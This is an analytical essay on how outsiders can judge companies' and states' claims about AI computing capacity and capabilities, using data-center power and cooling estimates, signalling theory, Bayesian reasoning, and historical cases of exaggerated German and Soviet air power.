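# Whether observable resources make claimed AI compute and capabilities credible

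## What parties claim and what outsiders can see

AI developers and governments make public statements about how much computing power they have and what their AI systems can do. Investors, customers, regulators and rival governments act on these statements, usually without being able to check them at the source. But large-scale computing requires buildings, electricity, cooling equipment, specialized chips and a lot of money, and outsiders can observe some of these. The question is how far such observations can support or refute a claim.

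On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, run by his AI company xAI, was the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power. The cooling in place was enough for about 350 megawatts, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). Musk could have checked the site's power meters, while Epoch had satellite photographs that show the cooling fans clearly enough to count.

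### Units

An AI data center is a building full of chips that do arithmetic very fast. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. The word "compute" covers two different quantities: the capacity of a set of chips, which is a rate, and the number of operations that went into a training run, which is a total. (A training run is the long computation that turns data into a finished model.)

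Chips differ considerably, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. The unit ignores memory and software, which both matter in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges this weakness but uses the unit for lack of a better one.

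A power figure can also mean either IT power, which is what the servers and network can draw, or facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information about a particular site.

For example, the first cluster at Colossus 2 has 239 MW of IT power and uses Nvidia GB200 chips. Dividing by 1.14 to allow for switches and other equipment outside the servers leaves 210 MW for the servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists a draw of 1,833 watts for a GB200 and its share of the server, so 210 MW can power about 114,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the peak rate of an H100, which makes roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, reported approximately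 110,000 chips in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) accordingly lists 278,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate from power is about 4% higher.

Outsiders can also estimate a site's computing capacity from its visible cooling equipment. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, had counted 119 chillers at the site by 22 August 2025, months before SpaceX filed its prospectus. It estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling and inferred that the site held about 110,000 GB200s. Musk often posts about his data centers, so his posts may have informed the estimate.

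The same factors imply that one gigawatt (GW) runs about 546,000 GB200s if it means server power, 478,000 if it means IT power, and 342,000 if it means facility power at a ratio of 1.4. The chip count can therefore vary by a factor of 1.6 without anyone exaggerating. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) defines "gigawatt-scale" even more loosely, as designed to "generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more" of electrical power, so a site that could generate a gigawatt but had only enough chips to use half of it would qualify. When OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to guess which kind of power it meant. Epoch assigned a 90% probability to IT power, partly because the other reading implied a surprisingly low number of chips.

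### From money to capabilities

To build a capable AI system, a developer buys chips, supplies them with power, and uses them to run the training computation that produces the model and its capabilities. Outsiders can see the early steps much better than the later ones.

Listed companies publish their capital spending, and a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion by Epoch AI's reckoning, $26 billion of it for servers and network. Contracts sometimes surface as well. SpaceX's listing documents revealed that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing, as The Decoder (2026) reported. But companies have some choice in what they disclose. An earlier draft of the SpaceX prospectus put the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* records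 that the company took the number out. (It is so low that it presumably covers the building and not the chips.)

Reported spending can be used to check compute estimates based on power capacity. Epoch AI used OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 to estimate that the company had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The estimate based on the company's disclosed power capacity was 1.74 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Outsiders measured neither the spending nor the power capacity, so the close match for 2025 is evidence that the accounts are consistent, which is weaker than evidence that they are true.

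Chip makers often do not publish exact sales, so totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder (2026) noted of Epoch's worldwide count. Locating the chips is harder. A company that rents chips abroad over the internet has no building of its own to photograph. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China can draw on about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and that about 1 million of them are in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

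The buildings are the most visible link because AI chips give off so much heat. A rack of current Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. All of that power becomes heat, which usually leaves through large machines on the roof or beside the walls. Some designs are harder to recognize from outside, such as a standard Amazon building, which has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of chips.

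A photograph doesn't show what type of chip a site has or who uses it. The type matters because sites differ in how much computing capacity they get per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. An observer who compared the two sites by power alone would overestimate Huawei's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The user of the chips may also differ from the owner. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, but Anthropic uses all of them under a May 2026 agreement.

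With the training run the view from outside mostly ends. The arithmetic is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak operations that does useful work during the run. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. The Information reported that xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, was getting about 11%, citing someone who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival told the outlet that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations at its eight-bit peak, but only 6.2 × 10²⁶ at 40% utilization and 1.7 × 10²⁶ at 11%. Satellite images can't show this difference, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, on leaks, or on working backwards from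 the model.

How well outsiders can estimate the computing resources behind a model depends on how the developer releases it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and examine its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If it is closed, outsiders get only its answers to their questions and whatever the developer writes about it. In both cases, they don't see the failed runs and side experiments, which also used chips.

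Outsiders can test the capabilities of any model they have access to, but not those of models that a developer keeps to itself. Scores will vary with the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts.

### Four kinds of claim

A party's claim about its currently installed capacity is about something physical, and photographs, permits and power equipment can contradict this kind of claim better than any other.

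When capacity is only planned, outsiders may have nothing to observe yet. On 27 November 2026 Musk named a proposed site in Arizona Colossus 3, and SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW for it, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI puts the combined facility power of all 96 sites in its directory at 19.6 GW. Governments also announce targets. A Chinese government program aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaFLOP/s (3 × 10²⁰ operations per second) in 2025 (Hanso, 2025). That target counted 32-bit operations, so it does not convert neatly into H100-equivalents.

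Plans also slip without anyone having lied. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast in November 2025 that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. Epoch's later records show that the site had 490 MW of IT power in early April, which implies under 700 MW of facility power, and that it had passed 1 GW by mid-June. But describing planned capacity as if it already exists is one of the easier ways to exaggerate.

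Claims about the compute used to train a particular model describe past activity inside a data center. The Chinese company Meituan says that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that is technically plausible. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made a similar kind of claim when it stated a low training cost for one of its models. Proof that a company owns the chips would not settle either claim, because the chips could have been running something else.

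The fourth kind of claim is about what a model can do, which people test by using the model. None of the four kinds implies the others. For example, a developer that rents all its computing power can have a better model than the developer that owns the largest cluster in the world.

### Who gains from a larger or a smaller number

Companies and states can have reasons to exaggerate their AI compute and capabilities. A company raising money wants investors to believe in its growth, and one selling access to its models wants buyers to believe that it can serve them. A state may want a rival to think that the race is already lost, or that export controls have failed and might as well be lifted.

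Understatement gets less attention than exaggeration. It is usually aimed at people who have the power to forbid something. A developer that needs permits for its generators has reason to make a project look small, and a company that obtained chips in violation of export controls has reason not to disclose how many it holds. Governments may also prefer that a rival not feel threatened. A state under export controls is therefore hard to interpret, because it has reasons both to overstate and to understate its resources and may do each for different audiences.

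A party may also be tempted to overstate figures at one point in the chain and understate them at another, so readers cannot assume that its numbers all err in the same direction. A developer will normally want its cluster to sound large, but reporting little compute for a model can make its engineers look efficient. A small figure is also convenient if some of the chips were illegal.

Parties also make claims about each other. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of what OpenAI had. Epoch AI treats the estimate as potentially biased and gives it wide error bars. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which if anything suggests that the estimate is too high, even though OpenAI might be expected to understate a competitor's capacity. Cheaper chips or growth late in the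 year could explain why Anthropic's share was lower for spending than for capacity.

### What an upper limit can settle

An observer who knew everything about a site's hardware could set utilization to 100% in the formula above to calculate the most training compute that the site could have produced in a given period. The observer could then rule out any claim above that limit, but could not confirm a claim below it from the hardware alone.

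A developer can fall short of the limit for several reasons. Its chips may be idle. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average. The chips may also be unsuited to the job. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 1's mix of chip types supposedly made it unfit for training xAI's own model. The software may be poor, which is why Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips to domestic ones with similar specifications. Finally, another party may be renting the data center.

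A party may also understate its compute. An observer who finds a lot of compute disproves a claim to hold little, but not a claim to have used little for a particular model, because the rest may have been idle or used for other work.

To put an upper limit on what a company or state could do, an observer must find all of its sites and all of its rented capacity, and nobody is close to that. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its directory covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The limit for a single site is also imprecise. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an observer can't use them to refute a claim that is 20% too high, but probably can refute one that is three times the true value.

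A limit on operations does not set a limit on capabilities either, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations. The Institute for Progress study that ServerNews describes puts the United States' computing capacity for training at about 16 times China's, but the leading Chinese models trail the American ones by only about six and a half months. The study attributes this partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. The comparison is rough, because the American total is spread over several companies and no single model gets all of it. Still, someone who knew only the two national totals would probably have guessed a much longer lag.

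## Signalling theory: when visible resources support a claim

A developer can announce that it has a gigawatt of chips whether or not it does. Signalling theory describes when an observer can use developers' actions to tell those that have the chips from those that don't. Economists and political scientists developed the theory to study job applicants and governments close to war, so it needs some adapting before it applies to data centers.

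### Why rivals cannot simply tell each other the truth

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two rational governments would fight when war is costly for both and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. One reason may be private information, which is what each government knows about its own forces and determination that the other does not. Sharing this information would help both sides see which settlements are possible, but Fearon argues that they don't share it because each also wants better terms for itself. A government that looks strong may get larger concessions, so it has a reason to exaggerate, as the Soviet Union did about its missiles in the late 1950s. It also has reasons to conceal information, because disclosure may expose a weakness or spoil a surprise attack.

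Fearon uses a small model to show why an announcement achieves nothing when making it leaves the speaker no worse off, whether it is true or false. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk. In the model, state B can announce how much of a disputed territory it would fight for before state A decides how much to seize. If A seized less whenever B sounded tough, B would always sound tough, whether or not it meant to fight, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. So A seizes the same amount whatever B says.

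This hurts honest speakers as well. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders expected to hear it whether or not Russia meant it. Their foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Fearon's example for capability, as opposed to willingness to fight, is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds if it attacked immediately. Fearon suggests that states' reasons to hide their capabilities and plans help explain disagreements like this one, though he concedes that nobody had worked out the theory.

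Claims can carry some information even when they are easy to make. Fearon notes that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes how a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, which gives a government a reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. A boast about compute might work the same way if it could provoke a rival into tightening export controls. A state with few chips would then be taking a risk by bluffing, although it might still think the risk worth taking.

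Credible figures for compute and capabilities would also address only one of Fearon's explanations for war, that states are uncertain of each other's strength. Rational states can fight even when they know each other's strength, if one of them cannot commit to keeping a bargain later. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligent AI and considers the commitment problem more serious.

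### A cost that only the capable party will pay

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an action can make a claim credible even though an announcement cannot. In his example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Workers can get an education, but it does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier.

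Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, so he won't get it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, so he will get it if *y\** is below 2. With a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 if he studied and a more productive worker with 1.25, and either would have 1 if he didn't. Only the more productive workers would study, so the employer could rely on the diploma. With a threshold of 0.8 everyone would study, and with a threshold of 2.5 nobody would, so in both cases the employer couldn't tell who was more productive.

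The general condition for an action to separate the two parties is:

cost to the capable party < value of being believed < cost to the pretender

An action that meets this condition is a costly signal. The name is a little misleading, because even a high cost is no use unless it differs between the two parties.

The cost difference between honest companies and pretenders has another source with data centers than in Spence's example. Concrete and chillers cost roughly the same for everyone, but a company that has chips needs the building anyway, so it pays nothing extra for the signal. A pretender has to pay for a building it has no use for. Suppose an empty building costs $8 billion and being believed is worth $5 billion. A pretender would lose $3 billion by building one, so the building supports the claim. If being believed is worth $20 billion, a pretender would profit from an empty building,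 so the building is much weaker evidence. The same photograph can therefore be strong evidence when a company is trying to impress customers but weak evidence when a state is trying to impress a rival, because being believed may be worth more to the state. How strong it is in each case also depends on the cost of a convincing decoy.

Spence also points out that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless for another, because it is informative only about abilities that make it less costly to send. Good research doesn't make chips cheaper. A rich developer with mediocre engineers can buy as many as one with excellent engineers, so a large cluster is good evidence of compute and wealth but poor evidence of the ability to use them. For example, The Information reported 11% utilization for xAI's half a million chips.

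Spence's argument also relies on feedback that observers of AI compute don't always get. His employers find out after hiring how productive a worker is, and they revise their beliefs if the diploma turns out to mean nothing. Observers of AI companies sometimes get similar feedback, as when the SpaceX prospectus gave about the same number of chips as SemiAnalysis had inferred from the chillers. A government estimating a rival's secret computing capacity may wait years for such feedback or never get it, and may keep using a bad rule of thumb in the meantime.

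### Signals and indices

Spence took the terms "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who distinguished them in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). For Spence, a signal is an observable feature that people can alter, such as education, and an index is one they cannot alter at will, such as age. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes Jervis's indices as too costly or too integral to the actor to fake.

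Jervis's version is more useful for AI because a developer with enough money can change almost anything about itself. The practical test is whether the thing on display could exist without the capacity it is supposed to demonstrate.

A developer without the claimed compute or capabilities could clearly still announce them, name a planned cluster, or report a test score for its own unreleased model. An application for land or grid power costs more than a press release but still commits the applicant to little. Buildings, substations and chillers give a claim moderate support, because they are expensive and hard to hide, but a developer can build them without installing any chips.

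Chips that an outsider has counted and tested are an index of installed compute. Measured power draw is nearly one, but electric heaters could produce the same reading. Neither is an index of the compute used in a particular training run, so whether something counts as a signal or an index depends on the claim being made.

For capabilities, the index is performance under conditions that the observer controls. A developer can make a model underperform, but cannot make it solve hard new problems beyond its ability unless someone gives it the answers. An open-weight model is stronger evidence, because the developer has no control over the test. Both kinds of evidence establish only a minimum, because the developer may have a stronger model that it has not shown to anyone.

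Real hardware can also mislead observers who look at the wrong feature. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet ships in the Cold War looked more formidable than American ones, even though the American technology was far better. Soviet designers put missiles, guns and antennae on the upper decks, while American designers stored missiles inside the hull. Ranking data centers by the size of the building or the power line is a similar mistake, because sites such as Huawei's and Colossus 2 differ in computing capacity per megawatt.

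### Four kinds of cost

A party can also back its words with costly signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for a government to do this. The government can sink costs in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops, and it bears those costs whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, usually with a public commitment, so that it suffers politically at home only if it fails to follow through.

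Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two types differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. That leaves two other combinations, which he named installment costs and reducible costs. Building an American nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table extends them to claims about compute.

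| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | Counterpart for a claim about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | In advance, whatever happens later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | A building and power lines that the owner cannot resell |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Legal penalties for a false figure in a prospectus |
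| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers | Maintenance and power contracts, year after year |
| Reducible | In advance, but later conduct can offset it | Investments in more interpretable models | A data center whose owner recovers the cost by selling computing time |

Most of this work, including CSET's, is about intentions, such as whether a state will fight or whether a company will keep a promise to test its models. Intentions can change, whereas the number of chips in a building today is a fact and so is easier to verify in principle. The separating condition also applies to claims about existing resources. Spence originally wrote about ability, and in Fearon's 1995 article, a signal of "willingness or ability" must be one that a weaker state might not wish to send.

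The logic of sunk costs applies only partly to claims about compute. A government can show determination by spending money on almost anything, as long as the expense would deter a less determined government. A developer that wants to show it has compute must spend money on things that are of little use without compute. Spending a billion dollars on advertising, for example, shows that the developer had the money but not that it has compute.

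A tied-hands signal is credible only if someone will eventually find out whether the claim was false. When a government threatens war and backs down, everyone can see it, but a false chip count can stay hidden indefinitely. The form of a statement therefore matters. SpaceX faces legal liability to investors if its prospectus misstates the number of chips at Colossus 2, whereas Musk presumably risked much less by calling the site a gigawatt cluster in a social media post. A state faces no such liability for misstating its national compute, so its claims remain cheap talk unless inspectors can check them.

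Reducible costs may be the best fit for data centers. An owner with working chips can rent them out and earn back the investment, while the owner of an empty building cannot. The building is therefore a reducible cost for an honest party and a sunk cost for a pretender, the difference Spence's condition requires. Installment costs add to this difference over time, because a three-year bluff requires three years of security guards, maintenance and plausible power bills.

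In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a free statement only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. But the experiments measured how credible people found a signal, not whether it was true.

CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Both points apply to compute. A company normally builds a data center to run models, so a foreign government that treats the site as a message from the state may mistake a business decision for state strategy. Revealing capacity can also conflict with security.

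### How far evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on the difference between cheap and costly evidence. An observer needs to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose the observer starts out 50% sure that a developer has the cluster it claims. The observer then sees evidence, perhaps a finished building with enough cooling, that would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false:

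(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose that the observer has only the developer's statement. A developer with the cluster would make it with probability 0.9, but one without the cluster would make it with probability 0.8, because it also wants the investment:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The building raises the observer's belief from 50% to 90%, while the statement raises it only to 53%. An honest developer is equally likely to produce either kind of evidence, so the whole difference comes from how likely a dishonest developer is to produce each. The separating condition helps estimate that likelihood. If a fake costs more than it could bring in, few dishonest developers will build one, so the likelihood is low.

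The ratio of the two probabilities is often easier to work with. It is 9 for the building and 1.125 for the statement, and the observer multiplies the prior odds by it. Someone who thought the claim 10% likely, at odds of 1 to 9, would move to even odds, or 50%, after seeing the building, or to about 11% after hearing the statement instead.

Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would multiply the odds by 81 and raise a 50% belief to nearly 99%. But evidence about the same site is rarely independent. Anyone who built a decoy would also file for permits and connect it to the grid, so the permits add little once the observer has allowed for a decoy. Ten announcements of the same gigawatt by a chief executive are not ten independent pieces of evidence either.

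The ratio of the two probabilities can also be close to zero, as when a site said to run a gigawatt of chips has cooling for only 350 megawatts. Such a shortfall is stronger evidence against a claim than ample cooling could be for it. The exact probabilities in any real case are guesses. A party that knows which evidence its observers rely on will also focus on faking that evidence.

### Why a strong party may hide

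*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) examines a case in which the capable party, unlike those discussed so far, hid its strength. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders deciding whether to advance into North Korea looked for signs that China would intervene. They saw no large troop movements across the border, no preparations in Beijing for air raids and no mobilization of the economy. In late November, the American command in the Far East estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops.

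China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country. They had marched over mountain roads, camouflaged themselves by day and stopped moving whenever an aircraft appeared. Slantchev asks why China hid them, when it wanted to keep the Americans out of the north and a visible army might have done that without a fight. But a visible army would also have been a target for American bombers, and the United States might have sent more forces.

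His model turns this into a calculation. Two players dispute a prize worth 1. The first is either strong or weak, and the second does not know which. The first makes a demand, and if the second rejects it they fight, but the second can spend money on extra arms beforehand. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose the extra arms cost 0.10. Against a weak opponent they lower his chance of winning from 30% to 25%, a gain of 0.05, which is not worth the money. Against a strong one they lower it from 70% to 50%, a gain of 0.20, which is. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is strong, the second player buys the arms when

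0.20*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.10

which means when *q* is at least one third. A strong player who keeps his rival's suspicion below one third therefore wins 70% of the time instead of 50%. To manage this he has to make the modest demand that a weak player would make, and so he gives up part of what he could have gained at the negotiating table. Slantchev shows that a strong player will sometimes accept that trade.

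A state with a large stock of chips can face the same choice if its rival's possible response is tighter export controls or sabotage. Concealment is the better option when the harm from that response would outweigh the benefit of a reputation for strength. A state might also reveal enough compute to be taken seriously and hide whatever would provoke the response.

Some capabilities are worth hiding because they stop working once the opponent learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast a new tank, which still works after the enemy has heard of it, with the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

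Green and Long advise policymakers to ask first whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. In contrast, CANOPY WING, a reported American program for jamming Soviet command systems, stayed secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly cheaply. In their later journal article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they conclude that states are more likely to signal a capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.

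A data center, like the tank, works as well after a rival has photographed it as before, although the rival now knows where to aim. An AI system's knowledge of a flaw in somebody's software is more like the submarine tracking, since the owner can repair the flaw on learning of it. A rival that learns of a better training method can copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised this risk, the diffusion of technology, in *Correspondence*, in reply to Green and Long. On this reasoning, developers and states should be fairly willing to show their data centers and much more secretive about methods and cyber tools. Outsiders then see a biased sample, which includes a lot of compute but few of the things that determine how well a party uses it.

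Green and Long also want policymakers to consider deception, which can show what a capability does while hiding how it works, at least for a time. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology was real while feeding it false details. A developer that sells access to a closed model does something similar without the false details. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* treats the channel and manner of disclosure as part of the decision.

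Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that the opacity of AI and the incentives for secrecy make it especially difficult for armed forces to signal their AI capabilities by displaying them. Unlike a missile in a parade, a decision-support program looks like any other software on a screen.

### What silence is worth

Hiding by strong parties makes the absence of a display much less informative, but it only slightly reduces what an observer can learn from a visible one. With the probabilities used above for the building, an observer who looks for it and finds nothing should lower a 50% belief that the party is strong to 10%. If half of the strong parties hide, the probability that a strong party builds in plain view falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while weak parties still put up a convincing fake with probability 0.1. Finding nothing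 then lowers the belief only to 36%. Seeing a building still raises it to 83%, which is only a little less than before.

Slantchev also concludes from his model that the absence of a costly signal does not unambiguously reveal weakness. He adds that democracies may be at a disadvantage because they find it harder to conceal their resolve. What an observer can infer from a lack of visible compute therefore depends on the country. An American company with shareholders, local permit hearings and competitors who watch its sites would struggle to hide a gigawatt data center, so if nobody has found one, the company probably doesn't have it. A government that controls its press and can scatter chips over many ordinary buildings has a better chance of hiding the same capacity, so finding nothing there is weaker evidence that the capacity doesn't exist.

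## Exaggerated forces: German and Soviet air and missile power, 1936–1961

Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1950s controlled their press and watched foreign visitors closely, so outsiders had little evidence of the size of their air and missile forces beyond what the two governments chose to show. Foreign observers overestimated these forces, and historians now have good enough records to see where the observers went wrong.

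### The German air force before Munich

In March 1935 the German government announced that it had an air force, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. Hitler told visiting British ministers that month that it was already as strong as the Royal Air Force, though three months earlier it had at most 584 operational aircraft.

Germany's new air force, the Luftwaffe, then had to look as strong as Hitler had said it was. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how its officials staged mass flyovers. Some of the "bombers" were transport aircraft repainted to look as if they had bomb bays, and the fighters did not yet have suitable weapons. The officials also showed off the Do-17, a bomber that had outpaced several foreign fighters at air shows. German engineers had built the demonstration model by hand, and the later aircraft had smaller engines and were considerably slower. The American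 aviator Charles Lindbergh toured the factories, flew some of the aircraft and left convinced that Germany could mass-produce them.

In August 1938, while Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, General Joseph Vuillemin, chief of staff of the French air force, came to see German air power for himself. A photograph caption in Oorlogsbronnen's *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin* dates his arrival to 16 August and mentions a program of air force sites and aircraft plants. His hosts demonstrated dive bombing and had a new fighter overtake his transport at high speed. *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet* (Phillips, 2018) reports that he afterwards warned his government that French squadrons could hold out against the Luftwaffe for a week at most. According to MILAVIA's *French air force before WW2*, he repeated the warning in a letter to Prime Minister Édouard Daladier. Daladier took the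 letter to the Munich conference in September, where Britain and France let Germany take the Czech borderlands. Gordon writes that British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain brought Lindbergh's assessment to the same conference.

The Luftwaffe was in poor shape in the summer of 1938, though a visitor watching a flypast could not have seen it. The International Churchill Society (2015) puts the share of its combat aircraft ready for operations at barely over 50%, with pilots still largely untrained. The Luftwaffe's chief of supply noted after the Munich crisis that it had had no reserves of first-line aircraft. *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the force, records that in June 1938 Germany's storage tanks held only 25% of the fuel it would need on mobilization, and as little as 6% of the aviation lubricants.

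But much of the German air strength was real. The aircraft industry grew from 4,000 workers in January 1933 to 204,100 by the autumn of 1938. The He-111 had entered service as an airliner, with a smoking lounge amidships that left room for a bomb bay, and the military version went into mass production soon after the 1935 announcement. German crews also tested their aircraft and tactics during 32 months of combat in Spain. The government hid some of its spending while exaggerating the results. Its published budget for 1936 showed about 340 million reichsmarks for the military, while a secret budget came to over 3 billion. A foreign analyst who trusted the published figure would have underestimated military spending by a factor of about nine.

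Vuillemin's tour probably changed less than the story suggests. HistClo's *Munich Crisis*, not a strong source, says that he and his predecessor were already pessimistic before he went. He also knew the state of his own squadrons, and the Germans could not deceive him about that. The display presented the force that Germany would soon have as one it already had. By May 1940 the Luftwaffe could help to defeat France within weeks, but the French and British at Munich were deciding whether to fight in 1938. A 1939 journal article, *The German Air Force*, already held that claims of German superiority had "played their part" in forming opinion at the time of Munich. That seems about right, but it falls short of saying that the bluff decided the outcome.

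Nobody corrected the error in time. Allied arms inspectors had left Germany in January 1927, and military attachés then took over the job while the Germans monitored their travel. The detailed figures come largely from records that the Allies captured after the war. Gordon also notes that the British had for years accepted estimates of German air strength that were too low, and then switched to inflated ones within months.

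### The bomber gap

The Bison was a new Soviet jet bomber that could perhaps reach the United States. On 13 July 1955, the Soviet Union's Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that many, and began to project how many they would have in a few years.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains how analysts estimated future numbers of Soviet Bison bombers. The Bisons came from one factory in Moscow, and analysts worked out its floor space from German reconnaissance photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster at the rate American aircraft makers had observed in their own plants, and that the Soviets would build a second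 factory once the first reached peak production. This gave roughly 500 bombers by the early 1960s, and at one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. American targeting studies had separately concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States effectively. The agreement between the two figures was reassuring, but it supported the estimate only if the Soviets wanted to launch such an attack.

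A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor concluded from tail numbers that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force thought, and that production was about half what the Air Force believed. The tail numbers in the attachés' photographs ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the date of manufacture, and these dates left too little time for the factory to have built aircraft with the missing numbers. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh everything else it knew.

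American U-2 spy planes made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers, and CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the U-2 photographs with disproving this. According to Kaplan, the dispute continued until October 1957, when the agencies dropped their bomber projections because they had begun to worry about missiles instead. The photographs may have settled how many bombers the Soviets had in 1956 but not how many they would build. *The M-4 Bison*, on MiGFlug's aviation blog, puts the total number built at about 93.

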